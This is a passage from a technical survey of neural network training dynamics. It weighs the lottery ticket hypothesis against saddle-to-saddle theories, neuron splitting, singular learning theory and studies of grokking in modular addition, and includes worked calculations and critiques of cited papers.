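The objection is strongest against Kokotajlo's version. Frankle and Carbin required only that a subnetwork be able to learn the task, and a group of neurons might be easy to train even if it doesn't respond to dogs at the start. But Wentworth's point about the other connections still applies. If those connections change what a group of neurons computes, they can also change how it learns, as experiments by Martinelli and colleagues confirm.

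### The tangent space as an alternative

Wentworth proposed a different set of tickets. If the parameters change only slightly from their initial values θ₀, we can approximate the network's output on an input x by

f(x; θ₀ + Δθ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + Δθ · ∇f(x; θ₀),

where ∇f lists how sensitive the output is to each parameter. The tangent space at initialization is the set of all functions that this formula can produce with different choices of Δθ. In Wentworth's account, the random initialization determines this set of functions, and training picks one that fits the data. Every parameter can contribute to the chosen function, so the tickets are no longer separate groups of weights.

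The idea draws on research into very wide networks, whose individual parameters may move so little during training that the approximation remains accurate. It avoids Wentworth's own objection, because gradient descent can find a good combination of these functions without removing any connections. But the approximation can be very inaccurate when the parameters have to move far.

In the two-weight network, suppose both weights start at 0.01 and their product has to reach 1. The linear formula gives the output as 0.0001 + 0.01(Δa + Δb), so the two changes would have to add up to about 100. If we split this total equally, both weights become about 50 and their actual product is about 2,500. At the saddle, where both weights are zero, the linear formula predicts that changing the weights has no effect on the output.

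This is a serious limitation for an account of developmental stages. If a model is linear in its parameters and we train it on the squared error, using the whole dataset and very small steps, the training loss falls fastest at the beginning and more slowly from then on. It cannot stay on a plateau and then improve faster, as the two-weight network does. It also cannot form new features during training, because the features it combines are fixed at initialization.

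*Feature Purification* (2020) analyses a case in which features form. It proves that early in training, while accuracy is still around 50%, gradient descent is already developing a rich set of features from the random initial weights. During this phase, the pattern of active neurons changes so much that it correlates little with the pattern at initialization. The paper calls this process "lottery ticket winning" and describes it as fundamentally different from the tangent-space analysis. The tangent space may therefore be a useful description of very wide networks whose parameters barely move, but it cannot replace the conjecture in general.

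### Neurons that race to learn a feature

Another way to defend the conjecture is to treat single neurons as the tickets. Pinson (2026), in *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*, studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons that sort examples into two classes. Each neuron's incoming weights form a vector, and training turns this vector towards a target direction that the data determine for that neuron. Pinson found that the weights grow faster the closer the vector is to its target direction.

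We can see why from her equations for the beginning of training, when the network still gives both classes a probability of about one half. Let u be the length of a neuron's incoming weights, v the length of its outgoing weights, and δ the angle between the incoming weights and the target direction. If the outgoing weights already point the right way and we leave out the bias, the lengths change at the rates

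du/dt = k · v · cos δ and dv/dt = k · u · cos δ,

where k depends on the data and the learning rate. If u and v start out equal, the neuron's strength, which is their product, grows in proportion to e^(2kt·cos δ) as long as the angle stays fixed.

Small differences in direction therefore have large effects. Take two neurons with the same k, one with cos δ = 0.9 and the other with cos δ = 0.6. When the first has grown about 8,000 times stronger, the second has grown only about 400 times stronger. In practice, both neurons turn towards the target, so the second eventually grows just as fast, but it stays weaker. Once the leading neurons are strong enough to solve the task, the error shrinks, and so do the gradients for all the others. Those neurons stay weak, and pruning can remove them.

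Pinson tested this on a two-class task based on CIFAR-10. The angle between a neuron and its target at initialization largely predicted the neuron's final strength. In a smaller artificial task with four clusters of data, the loss fell in four steps. Before each drop, another group of neurons finished aligning with its target direction. In this setting, the race produces something like developmental stages, and the initial weights largely determine which neurons take part in each one.

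The theory requires a network with one hidden layer and small initial weights. The set of examples that activates a neuron must also stay the same over the period being analysed, because only then does the neuron behave like a linear unit with a stable target. Pinson argues that this holds for some neurons during certain intervals. It does not hold throughout the early phase in *Feature Purification*, where these sets change dramatically. Some kinds of early selection therefore don't require fixed sets, but Pinson's growth rates depend on them.

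Her work builds on the neural race reduction, which Saxe and colleagues introduced in 2022. It treats a ReLU network as a collection of linear networks, each active only for certain inputs. Martinelli and colleagues also cite Edelman and colleagues (2023), who studied tasks in which only a few of the inputs determine the answer. In these tasks, some neurons start with weights that, by chance, let them identify the relevant inputs from less data, and a wider network is more likely to contain such a neuron. If each neuron had a 1% chance of starting with such weights, a layer of 100 neurons would have a 63% chance of containing at least one, and a layer of 500 would have a 99.3% chance. Width does act like a parallel search in this case, but the number of candidates grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

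This defence keeps the idea that training favours parts of the network with good initial weights. It gives up the enormous number of tickets that made the original explanation striking. It also gives up the idea that tickets are independent, because the winning neurons stop the others from developing. A neuron that would have learned the feature on its own can fail to learn it because another neuron was closer to the target.

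Martinelli and colleagues describe such accounts as promising and say they do not claim that the lottery properties never hold. They suggest that the properties may hold where researchers can treat neurons separately, for example in shallow networks, with linear neurons, or when the inputs are at right angles to each other. But they object that a single neuron is not what Frankle and Carbin meant by a ticket. They argue that anyone who wants to keep the lottery explanation should define the new kind of ticket precisely and state the conditions under which more tickets improve the chance of success.

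Those conditions would be harder to state for the induction circuit, because its previous-token and induction heads are useful mainly in combination. How fast one head develops depends on how far the other has developed, so a head's own initial weights cannot determine its speed the way a neuron's starting angle does in Pinson's networks. Pairs of heads could still race each other, but the theory for single neurons does not describe such a race.

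## Saddles, unused neurons and how the two descriptions connect

In Pinson's races, a neuron stays weak for a long time and then grows quickly, as the weights a and b do when they start near the saddle of the loss (1 − ab)². If we replace the 1 in that loss with any positive target s, we can calculate exactly when the growth happens.

### When a feature arrives

Take the loss ½(s − ab)² and let the steps of gradient descent become vanishingly small, an idealization known as gradient flow. The weights then change at the rates

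da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab).

If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, and their product u = ab obeys

du/dt = 2u(s − u).

While u is tiny it grows exponentially, and as it approaches s the growth stops. It passes the half-way point s/2 at time

t = ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s),

where u₀ is its starting value. Suppose a network has two such pairs of weights, one for a feature of strength 4 and one for a feature of strength 1, and both products start at 0.001. The strong feature arrives at about t = 1.04 and the weak one at about t = 3.45. The total loss starts near 8.5, drops to a plateau near 0.5, and later falls to zero.

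A feature takes ln 9/s to rise from 10% to 90% of full strength, which is 0.55 for the strong feature and 2.2 for the weak one. The product's starting value affects only the wait before this rise. If both products start at 0.000001, the features arrive at 1.90 and 6.91, and the flat stretch between the two rises grows from about 1.0 to 3.6. If they start at 0.1, the rises overlap and there is almost no plateau.

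A large enough head start could reverse the order in which the network learns the two features. But for the weak feature to be learned as early as the strong one, its product would have to start at about 0.11, more than a hundred times higher, so the order in this example depends mostly on the data.

### Deep linear networks

Saxe and colleagues extended this kind of analysis to deep linear networks in 2014 and 2019. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) places it in a more general theory. The feature strengths become the singular values of the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs. A singular value decomposition splits that matrix into separate input-output patterns, and each singular value is the strength of one pattern. From small initial weights, a two-layer linear network learns the strongest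 pattern first, then the next strongest, so the rank of the map it computes rises step by step.

The stages are more distinct when the patterns differ more in strength. If the initial weights have size ε and the two strongest patterns have singular values s₁ and s₂, then by the time the first pattern's weights reach ordinary size, the second's have size roughly ε^(1 − s₂/s₁). With ε = 0.001 and singular values of 4 and 1, that is about 0.006. With singular values of 4 and 3.8, it is about 0.7, so the network learns the two patterns almost together.

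During this process, the weights of all the hidden neurons turn towards the strongest pattern at once, and each neuron contributes to representing it. A linear network can therefore go through clear stages without selecting a small subnetwork at any of them.

### Stages in nonlinear networks

Selection does appear when a neuron's contribution depends on the square of its incoming weights. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the equation dv/dt = v², where a weight's growth rate rises faster than the weight itself. If two weights start at 0.010 and 0.005, the smaller has only reached about 0.0099 when the larger reaches 1. Under exponential growth at equal rates, it would have reached 0.5. A modest initial advantage leaves one neuron far ahead, so the network starts using its neurons one at a time.

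The theory therefore distinguishes stages caused by the data from stages caused by the initialization, and Zhang and colleagues tested this distinction in simulations. They compared linear networks with linear self-attention, a simplified form of attention whose heads depend quadratically on their key and query weights. Making the singular values equal removed every plateau in the linear network except the first, but the attention model kept its plateaus. Adding units hardly affected the linear network, but adding heads shortened the attention model's plateaus, because the largest initial values lie closer together when there are more random draws.

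Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, approximate the whole sequence of stages in two-layer networks that start from small weights. They divide the neurons into active ones, which produce the current output, and dormant ones, whose output is negligible. On a plateau, the active neurons have already reached the best they can do together. Each dormant neuron adjusts its weights to increase its utility,

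U = average of (neuron's output × remaining error),

which is large if the neuron's output resembles what the network still gets wrong. A dormant neuron changes direction much faster than it grows. When one finally becomes strong enough to affect the error, it joins the active set, the active neurons adjust together, and the loss drops. The remaining dormant neurons then face a new error.

The approximation also predicts when each drop occurs. In the most common case, a neuron becomes active when its accumulated utility, calculated for weights scaled to length 1, reaches a threshold set by the logarithm of its initial size. For the two features above, starting at 0.001, this predicts activation at about 0.78 and 3.11. These times are earlier than the exact half-way times, partly because a neuron counts as active once the length of its weights reaches 1. Kunin and colleagues prove that the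 approximation becomes exact for diagonal linear networks, including the two-feature network, as the initial weights shrink to zero, but they have no general proof.

Other work reaches similar conclusions under different assumptions. *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* (2023) studies functions that depend on only a few of d inputs. It defines the leap as roughly the largest number of new inputs a network must discover at once, and conjectures that training time grows as d raised to the leap or to 2, whichever is larger. With 100 inputs, a leap of 3 would mean about a million units of time, while a leap of 1 or 2 would mean about ten thousand. For a certain class of functions, the paper proves that training finds the relevant inputs in sequence, moving from saddle to saddle. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) shows that the best direction of escape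 from the saddle at zero has nearly low-rank weights in the deeper layers. In layer 16, for example, the largest singular value is at least twice any other. The result does not cover escapes from later saddles.

Networks do not always learn in stages. Large random initial weights generally lead to smooth learning. Small ones do not guarantee stages either, and Zhang and colleagues expect that networks with the tanh activation function generally lack stages. Their analysis of the dynamics covers only two-layer networks, although some of their simulations of deeper networks show the same pattern.

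### Neuron splitting

The theories above rely on saddles where some neurons contribute nothing new. Fukumizu and Amari (1999) explained why wide networks have so many of them in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*.

Suppose training has brought a narrow network with one hidden layer to a critical point, where the slope of the loss with respect to every weight is zero. If we replace a neuron that has incoming weights w and outgoing weight v, we can use two copies that keep the incoming weights w but have outgoing weights γv and (1 − γ)v. These outgoing weights add up to v, so the wider network computes the same function and makes the same errors. The slope for each outgoing weight depends on those errors and the neuron's activity, which are unchanged, so it is still zero. The slope for each copy's incoming weights is the original slope multiplied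 by γ or 1 − γ, so it is also zero. This is true for every γ, so one critical point of the narrow network becomes a line of critical points in the wider one.

To see whether the wider network can escape, move the incoming weights of the copies in opposite directions, by (1 − γ)δ and −γδ. The first-order effects on the output cancel, and the loss changes by

½ · γ(1 − γ) · δᵀAδ,

where the matrix A depends on the remaining errors and on the curvature of the activation function. If A has both positive and negative eigenvalues, some choice of δ lowers the loss, and the whole line consists of saddles. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the points with γ between 0 and 1 are still local minima and the others are saddles. If all are negative, the points with γ below 0 or above 1 are the minima.

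A narrow network's minima therefore don't always become saddles in a wider one, although the theorem is often described that way. With a single input and no biases, A is one number, and part of the line remains a minimum unless that number is zero. Martinelli and colleagues report, however, that in realistic settings the lines almost always include some points from which a network can escape.

Fukumizu and Amari also used the mixed case to explain plateaus. Noisy training first settles on the stable part of the line, where every point computes the same function. It then drifts along the line at random until it reaches the unstable part, where the loss starts to fall again. This kind of plateau doesn't require small initial weights.

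### Escape dimensions

Martinelli and colleagues propose neuron splitting as an alternative to the lottery explanation of why width helps. An escape dimension is a direction at a critical point in which the loss curves downwards. Each redundant neuron can add as many escape dimensions as it has parameters, so minima that would trap a narrow network often no longer trap a wider one.

They demonstrated this with a four-neuron teacher. A three-neuron student got stuck at a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁴. They then split one neuron in the student's initial weights and trained the resulting four-neuron network. It followed almost the same path and slowed down at about the same loss, but then the two copies separated and all four neurons converged to the teacher's. A similar split from four neurons to five also lowered the loss, but that student ended at another local minimum.

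For a more global picture, they use formulas that Şimşek and colleagues published in 2021 to count the separate subspaces of saddles and of global minima that arise from redundant neurons. In general, the minima become more numerous once a network has about 1.5 times the width it needs. In a small case the change comes sooner. If a task needs four neurons, the formulas give these numbers:

| Width | Saddle subspaces | Global-minimum subspaces |
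|---|---|---|
| 4 | 51 | 24 |
| 5 | 181 | 360 |
| 6 | 603 | 3,720 |

These counts do not measure how likely training is to succeed. Minima already outnumber saddles two to one at width five, yet about a third of the five-neuron students failed in the earlier teacher-student tests, even though each contained a winning ticket. Martinelli and colleagues acknowledge that the count omits other critical points and does not measure the size of the region that leads to each minimum. The count also compares minima with saddles, which a network can usually leave, whereas the runs that fail permanently end in local minima.

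Training experiments provide more direct evidence. Martinelli and colleagues trained 50 student networks at each of several widths to imitate a 30-neuron network that classifies handwritten digits. At small widths, most students ended with a fairly high loss and a few with a low one. As width increased, more students reached a low loss, and the loss of the rest gradually fell. This fits the escape-dimension explanation well. It also gives winning tickets a more modest role, as starting points that happen to lie in the small regions from which even a narrow network can reach a good minimum.

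### Degeneracy at a saddle

Fukumizu had already proved that, in networks of this kind, the Fisher information matrix is singular at exactly those parameter settings where a narrower network could compute the same function. So the settings that create the inherited saddles are also those where classical statistics no longer applies and singular learning theory is needed. Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006) concluded that, at these singularities, standard criteria for choosing between models fail and training slows down or reaches a plateau.

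The simplest case is a neuron whose outgoing weight is zero, so its incoming weights can change without affecting the network's output. The network may not be at a critical point, because the slope of the loss with respect to the outgoing weight depends on how strongly the neuron's activity correlates with the remaining error. If they correlate, training can start using the neuron immediately. If the incoming weights are also zero, the neuron's activity doesn't depend on the input, and that slope is zero too. Fukumizu and Amari proved that critical points of this type are always saddles.

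When a neuron becomes useful, the data begin to constrain its weights. By the same count as for the regression model's normalization weights, a linear neuron with k incoming weights and one outgoing weight adds k/2 to the LLC when the task requires it, but only 1/2 when nothing is left for it to learn. In the two-feature example k is 1, so the LLC is the same in both cases and only the multiplicity differs, as with w₁²w₂². When k is greater than 1, each recruited neuron raises the LLC while the loss falls, which is the pattern Chen and colleagues observed in the toy model of superposition.

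A saddle complicates the measurement, because the exact LLC requires a minimum. Suppose the loss falls as −½hw² in an escape direction. As long as the sampler's pull γ is larger than nβh, that direction contributes

−½ · nβh / (γ − nβh)

to the estimate. With the settings that Hoogland and colleagues used for their language model, h = 1 subtracts about 0.14 and h = 3 about 0.93. Part of a rise in an LLC curve may therefore come from escape directions disappearing as the network leaves a saddle.

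Singular learning theory and the saddle theories also predict the same order of stages, but for different reasons. Learning a feature of strength s lowers the loss by ½s². A Bayesian learner adopts the feature when that improvement, multiplied by the number of examples n, exceeds the added complexity penalty, so the data needed grow roughly as 1/s². Under gradient flow, the waiting time grows roughly as 1/s. A feature ten times weaker than another therefore needs about a hundred times as many examples but only about ten times as many steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Both theories put the stronger feature first, so we cannot identify the mechanism from the order alone. The saddle theories give times in training steps, which the free energy formula cannot, but they predict rising complexity and do not explain the stages in which the LLC falls.

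Zhang and colleagues raise the possibility of a stronger connection. If all critical points came from splitting and unused units, then at every plateau the network would be computing something a narrower network could compute. Developmental stages would then correspond to a sequence of effective widths. But nobody has shown that these are the only critical points, and particular datasets may create others.

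### Gradient noise and simpler subnetworks

Noise can push training in the opposite direction, from a wider effective network to a narrower one. If two neurons have identical weights, they receive identical gradients and remain identical. If a unit is completely switched off, its gradient is zero and it stays off. Zhang and colleagues prove both results for any training set, so they also hold for each small batch. The gradients in SGD are still noisy at these simpler configurations, but the noise has no component that leads out of them.

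Suppose each step multiplies a small weight by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. On average the weight grows by 5% per step, as we would expect in an escape direction. But one step of each kind together multiply the weight by 0.9, so after 50 of each it has shrunk to about half a percent of its original size. The average is high only because a few runs grow enormously. A typical run converges to zero, even though the average gradient points away from it.

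In *Stochastic Collapse* (2023), Feng Chen, Kunin and colleagues argue that gradient noise attracts SGD towards simpler subnetworks. Martinelli and colleagues cite it for the related point that nearly flat saddle regions can slow training or even trap it. If SGD collapses to a simpler subnetwork late in training, that could be one reason the LLC falls. Such collapses would also complicate the lottery ticket hypothesis, since a pruned network might be small because training had switched off or merged the other neurons, whatever their initial weights.

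### Degeneracy and compression

A degenerate network should be easier to compress, because many parameter settings work equally well. The volume definition of the LLC implies that an ideal code needs roughly λ log₂ n bits, plus smaller terms, to describe a setting whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. For n = 1,000 examples, that is about 70 bits for the 5-gon in the toy model of superposition and 85 for the 6-gon. The usual formula, which counts all 18 parameters, gives about 90 bits for both.

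Pruning exploits only some kinds of degeneracy. It can remove a neuron whose outgoing weight is zero without changing the network's output. Two identical neurons are also redundant, but if each has half of the original outgoing weight, neither looks unimportant, and deleting one removes half of their joint contribution. They should be merged instead. In a linear network that has learned one pattern, every neuron may carry part of it, so the weights have low rank but are not sparse. Zhang and colleagues find that data-driven stages tend to produce such low-rank weights, while stages driven by initialization tend to produce sparse ones. A low LLC therefore does not imply that magnitude pruning will find a small subnetwork.

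Zhang and colleagues cite Gromov and colleagues (2025), who removed up to half of the deeper layers from large transformers and preserved their performance with a small amount of further training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that deep networks with skip connections, which let signals bypass a layer, might learn more complex solutions by starting to use additional layers. However, evidence that a trained network can do without certain layers doesn't establish when it began to use the others.

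### How much the initial weights decide

At one of these saddles, the full network behaves like a smaller one. The two accounts are closest here, because the unused directions count as degeneracy in singular learning theory and pruning can sometimes remove them. But this similarity is in what the network computes at that point in training, and it does not establish that the smaller network was selected at initialization.

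A linear network may have no chosen subnetwork. In the quadratic case, the unit with the largest initial weights tends to win, which is much closer to a lottery, although the tickets are single units. Kunin and colleagues' theory lies between these cases. During a plateau, dormant neurons barely affect the error and so develop independently, which is one of the premises of the lottery argument. The premise fails at the next drop, when the newly active neuron changes the error that all the others respond to. By then the dormant neurons have already turned towards the earlier error, so their original directions may be poor predictors of which will be useful next.

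In a run with no noise, the initial weights and the data determine everything that follows. The conjecture has to mean more than this, for example that the eventual winner already had some advantage we could have detected by training it alone. The split student with four neurons is a clear counterexample to that idea. Two of its neurons began with identical incoming weights and almost identical outgoing ones, and followed the same path until they reached the saddle. There, the tiny difference between them grew until they had separate roles, though neither had been better suited to its role at the start.

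## Small tasks where early competition decides what is learned

Researchers can study more closely how much the initial weights determine what a network learns in modular addition, because they know what the trained network computes and can measure how close each neuron's random weights were to its final role. Modular addition is also the standard task for studying grokking, so researchers can compare singular learning theory and the lottery ticket hypothesis on the same transition.

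### Addition as rotation

Modular addition is addition on a clock with p hours. The network receives two numbers x and y between 0 and p − 1 and has to output the remainder of x + y after division by p. With p = 23, for example, 15 + 12 gives 4. The network receives each number only as a separate symbol, so the input doesn't indicate that 15 comes after 14.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the algorithm inside a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. The network represents each number as an angle. At frequency k, the number x becomes the angle ωx, where ω = 2πk/p, and adding two numbers means adding two angles. Full turns drop out, just as multiples of p do. The network then scores each possible answer z by

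cos(ω(x + y − z)),

which is largest when z is the correct sum.

A single frequency barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones. With p = 113 and k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and the answers next to it score 0.998. Other frequencies have near ties at different wrong answers, so when the network adds up several frequencies, only the correct answer scores highly on all of them.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same solution in a simpler network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons and p = 23. After training, each neuron's input weights formed a wave, cos(ωj + φ), over the 23 input numbers j. Its output weights formed a wave of the same frequency, cos(ωj + ψ), with ψ = 2φ.

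The reason for the doubled phase is easiest to see if the neuron squares its input. The weights for x and y add up to

2 cos(ω(x − y)/2) · cos(ω(x + y)/2 + φ).

Squaring this produces a term in cos(ω(x + y) + 2φ), so it doubles the phase as well as the angle. Output weights with phase 2φ then turn this term into the required cos(ω(x + y − z)), plus some terms that depend on φ. If the phases of the neurons are evenly spread, most of these extra terms cancel. The remaining terms raise the scores of 2x and 2y, but only half as much as the score of the correct answer. For 3 + 5, the network would favour 8, with smaller peaks at 6 and 10.

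He and colleagues trained their network with ReLU neurons rather than squaring ones. When they replaced the ReLU after training with a square or an absolute value, accuracy stayed at 100%. When they replaced it with a linear function or a cube, accuracy fell to about 4%, the rate expected from guessing among 23 answers. This is good evidence that the trained network relies on the part of the ReLU that behaves like a square.

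### Memorization, circuit formation and cleanup

Grokking appears when the network trains on only some of the pairs. Nanda and colleagues divided training into memorization, circuit formation and cleanup. In memorization, the network fits its training pairs but not the others. In circuit formation, the rotation circuit grows gradually while test accuracy stays low. In cleanup, the network loses its memorized answers, and test accuracy jumps. They tracked the circuit before it affected test accuracy by recalculating the loss using only the circuit's frequencies, and again with those frequencies removed.

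He and colleagues found a similar sequence when they trained on 75% of the pairs. By the end of memorization, at about step 2,200, the network correctly answered all the training pairs and about 70% of the test pairs. But the test pairs it got right were all ones it had seen in the opposite order, such as 5 + 3 after 3 + 5.

Each neuron already had a leading frequency at that point, along with smaller amounts of others. Over the next several thousand steps, the leading frequencies grew while weight decay removed the rest, and the test loss dropped sharply. From about step 10,000, weight decay was the main influence on training, and test accuracy slowly approached 100%. The sudden change in test accuracy therefore came after most of the network's frequencies were set.

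Weight decay matters because memorizing each answer separately takes more total weight than a general rule. One comment on the 2022 post *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* considers a model with 101 parameters trained by Adam, an optimizer that moves every parameter at about the same speed. One parameter contributes to all 100 training examples, each of the others contributes to a different one, and the parameters for each example must add up to 1. Adam raises all the parameters to ½. This fits the training data, but a new example gets only ½, from the shared parameter. The squared weights add up to 25.25. Weight decay then raises the shared parameter to 0.99 and lowers the others to 0.01, which reduces the sum to 0.99.

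In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) studied grokking on sparse parity, a task in which the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of a few relevant input bits are on. When the network grokked, a small group of neurons grew rapidly and came to dominate its predictions, while the others slowly shrank. They interpret grokking as a competition between a dense subnetwork that generalizes poorly and a sparse one that generalizes well. The sparse subnetwork eventually dominates, but this doesn't establish that it had an advantage at initialization.

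### How parts that are useless alone grow together

The rotation circuit needs suitable input and output weights, and neither helps much without the other. The parts of the induction circuit depend on each other in the same way. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda and Lieberum (2022) used lottery tickets to explain how gradient descent can build such circuits. Among the many random combinations in a large network, some may already work slightly, so the gradient strengthens them. As each part improves, the others become more useful and their gradients grow too, so the network's performance improves suddenly.

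We can calculate how much a partly formed component helps. Suppose the output is the product of several weights, the target is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. Under gradient flow, the product reaches ½ at these times:

| Necessary parts | Starting values | Time to half strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.01, 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 0.01, 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 99 |
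| 3 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.5 | 8 |

With one part, the loss falls fastest at the start. With two or more small parts, it follows an S-shaped curve, plateauing before it falls rapidly and levels off. When three parts are needed, having one already well developed shortens the plateau from 99 to 8, because each weight's gradient is multiplied by the values of the others. In an attention head, the parts are the key, query, value and output matrices. These must also point in compatible directions, and only their useful components strengthen one another.

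This supports a modest form of the lottery explanation, in which a lucky start decides which circuit forms soonest. The same S-curve also appears when no part has a head start, so it is not evidence that training found a ticket. The post also discusses a rival explanation, the random walk hypothesis. A commenter was unsure how the two differ, since both attribute the transition to gradients that accelerate once weak versions of all the parts exist. The lottery explanation requires those weak versions to exist at initialization, while a random walk could produce them later. A training curve alone can't distinguish these cases, but checkpoints from before the plateau might.

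### Frequencies racing inside a neuron

He et al. could look for the weak versions directly, because any set of 23 input weights is a constant plus a sum of 11 waves, one for each frequency. A randomly initialized neuron therefore contains all 11 frequencies. They use the term "lottery ticket mechanism" for the process that leaves the neuron with one frequency.

At a given frequency, let α be the size of the input wave, β the size of the output wave, and D = 2φ − ψ the mismatch between their phases. While the weights are small and the neurons square their inputs, these change at approximately the rates

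dα/dt = 2p · αβ · cos D,

dβ/dt = p · α² · cos D,

dD/dt = −p · (4β + α²/β) · sin D.

(The published version of the last equation has a minus sign inside the bracket, but the separate equations for the two phases give a plus.)

The mismatch shrinks towards zero, and both waves grow faster as it shrinks. A larger α makes β grow faster, and vice versa, as with the parts in the table. If two frequencies start at equal sizes but with mismatches of 20 and 70 degrees, the output wave for the second has grown only about sevenfold by the time the output wave for the first has grown a hundredfold.

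He and colleagues summarize their result as a proof that the frequency with the largest initial size and the smallest mismatch wins. But their theorem assumes that all frequencies start with the same size, so it covers only the effect of the mismatch. It holds with high probability for squaring neurons trained by gradient flow on all the pairs, starting from sufficiently small weights. The evidence for the effect of size comes from simulations, in which waves that started larger also ended up larger. For ReLU neurons, they analyze the gradient of a neuron that already has a single frequency and find that part of the gradient leaks into multiples of that frequency.

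During this early period, the frequencies do not affect one another, and neither do the neurons, so the fastest-growing frequency wins. As with the dormant neurons described by Kunin and colleagues, this independence lasts only while the outputs are too small to change the error much.

A frequency also differs from the tickets that pruning finds because it is spread over all of a neuron's input weights, so a mask that removes some weights would not isolate it. Bebchuk and Shavit cite Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2021), who allow for this by generalizing the lottery ticket hypothesis to other ways of writing the parameters. In modular addition, the network is sparse when described in waves instead of individual weights.

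Each neuron's role depends on chance, but the lottery has little effect on what a wide network computes. If each of 512 neurons gets one of 11 frequencies at random, about 47 neurons get each one, and the chance that any frequency is missing is practically zero. With 20 neurons, one or two frequencies would be missing on average. Missing frequencies could matter, because when He and colleagues built 128-neuron solutions by hand, the loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.03 with four and almost zero with all 11.

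### Tickets that grok sooner

If grokking consists of a sparse circuit replacing a dense one, a network that starts with only the sparse circuit's connections should generalize sooner. Bebchuk and Shavit report that Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2024) found this in *Lottery Tickets Accelerate Grokking*, where training sparse subnetworks identified during the generalizing phase on their own greatly reduced the delay before generalization.

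This is evidence that the choice of connections matters, but here too the mask comes from a trained network. A sparse network may also generalize sooner because it has less capacity to memorize. The usual controls for separating these explanations are a random mask of the same density and the same mask with new initial weights. If the original weights sped up grokking more than new ones did, that would support the idea that initialization had favoured this circuit.

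### Free energy and the LLC during grokking

Singular learning theory compares the memorizing and general solutions by their free energy, nL + λ log n, where λ is the LLC. Once the network has memorized its training pairs, both solutions have almost no training loss, so the first term is about the same for both and Bayesian inference favours whichever has the lower LLC. Here we would expect the LLC to fall while the training loss barely changes, unlike in the toy model of superposition, where the LLC rose as the loss fell.

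The amount of data determines which solution is simpler. Suppose memorizing each example adds ½ to the LLC, while the general solution has an LLC of 200 however many examples there are. Memorization is then simpler only when there are fewer than 400 examples. This could explain why a network trained on very little data never generalizes, but it doesn't explain grokking within a single run, where the number of examples is fixed.

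Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether free energy could still predict the length of the delay. The hypothesis is that the time between memorizing and grokking grows exponentially with the drop in free energy. It is based on the Arrhenius equation, which relates the speed of a chemical reaction to temperature and an energy barrier. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks to add modulo 53, using 40% of the pairs, and estimated the LLC before and after grokking in the 168 that grokked.

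The fitted line had the slope that Lakkapragada expected, but the fit was weak, with a low R² (the share of the variation that the line explains). The published formula also defines the change as the free energy before grokking minus the free energy after, which implies that the logarithm of the delay should rise with this quantity. The fitted line slopes downwards, so the result supports the hypothesis only if the plot uses the opposite sign.

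Two features of the design weaken the test further. First, the fit excludes the 332 networks that had not grokked, some of which might have done so after a longer wait, so the sample favours short delays. Second, in chemistry the speed of a change between two states depends on the barrier between them, not on the difference in energy, and a large drop in energy can lie behind a low barrier. Lakkapragada lists a principled way of estimating the barrier as future work.

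A second test used 60 runs of the toy model of superposition. The slope had the opposite sign to the slope in the grokking test, and the sign flipped when Lakkapragada used a simpler method to detect transitions. Lakkapragada called this test inconclusive.

The same paper also tested how LLC estimates change with problem difficulty. For a product of two matrices whose rank is at most r, acting on 100 inputs, the theoretical value is 100r − r²/2. The estimates followed a curve with leading terms 87.3r − 0.43r², which has the right shape but is about 11% below the theoretical value at full rank. The paper also cites a 2023 project by Panickssery and Vaintrob, which found that the LLC of networks that had learned addition modulo p grew in proportion to p.

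For polynomials of increasing degree, the estimates fell well below half the number of coefficients. A likely cause is that high powers of numbers below 1 are tiny. Changing the coefficient of x¹⁰⁰ hardly affects the loss when x is at most ½, so the sampler treats that direction as flat. Lakkapragada instead attributes the low estimates to the limited range of inputs, arguing that it lets different coefficients produce the same function. But two different polynomials cannot agree on a whole interval, so the model remains regular.

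The experiments therefore confirm some predictions about how the LLC scales, but they don't show that free energy determines when a network groks. They also don't isolate the central comparison between memorizing and general solutions, because the analysis of delays combines the LLC and the loss into a single quantity.

### Weight decay and the length of the delay

The grokking runs in *Feature Lottery?* (2026) give a clearer picture of what controls the delay. They used a one-layer transformer, addition modulo 97 and 30% of the pairs, with three runs at each level of weight decay:

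| Weight decay | Average step at which the network grokked |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8,900 |
| 0.7 | 16,633 |
| 0.5 | 22,433 |
| 0.3 | 38,150 |
| 0.2 | 88,033 |
| 0.1 | 147,167 |
| 0 | Not within 50,000 steps |

The delay was roughly proportional to the weight decay raised to the power −1.23. Networks with no weight decay may never grok, but the evidence for this is weaker than it appears in the table. Those runs stopped at 50,000 steps, when the average run with a weight decay of 0.1 or 0.2 had not grokked either.

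In Bayesian terms, weight decay corresponds to a prior that favours small weights, and the prior affects only the constant term in the free energy formula. Yet a tenfold change in weight decay changed the delay more than sixteenfold. With 50% of the pairs instead of 30%, the network grokked much sooner, at about step 1,250. More data should increase the general solution's advantage in free energy, so these runs are evidence against the idea that a larger drop takes longer, at least when the datasets differ.

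The study explains the delay with a clustering model that it attaches to the network's hidden states without influencing training. The model begins with all its cluster centres in one place. This arrangement becomes unstable when the model's precision β, the inverse of each cluster's variance, exceeds

β_c = 1/(largest variance of the hidden states in any direction).

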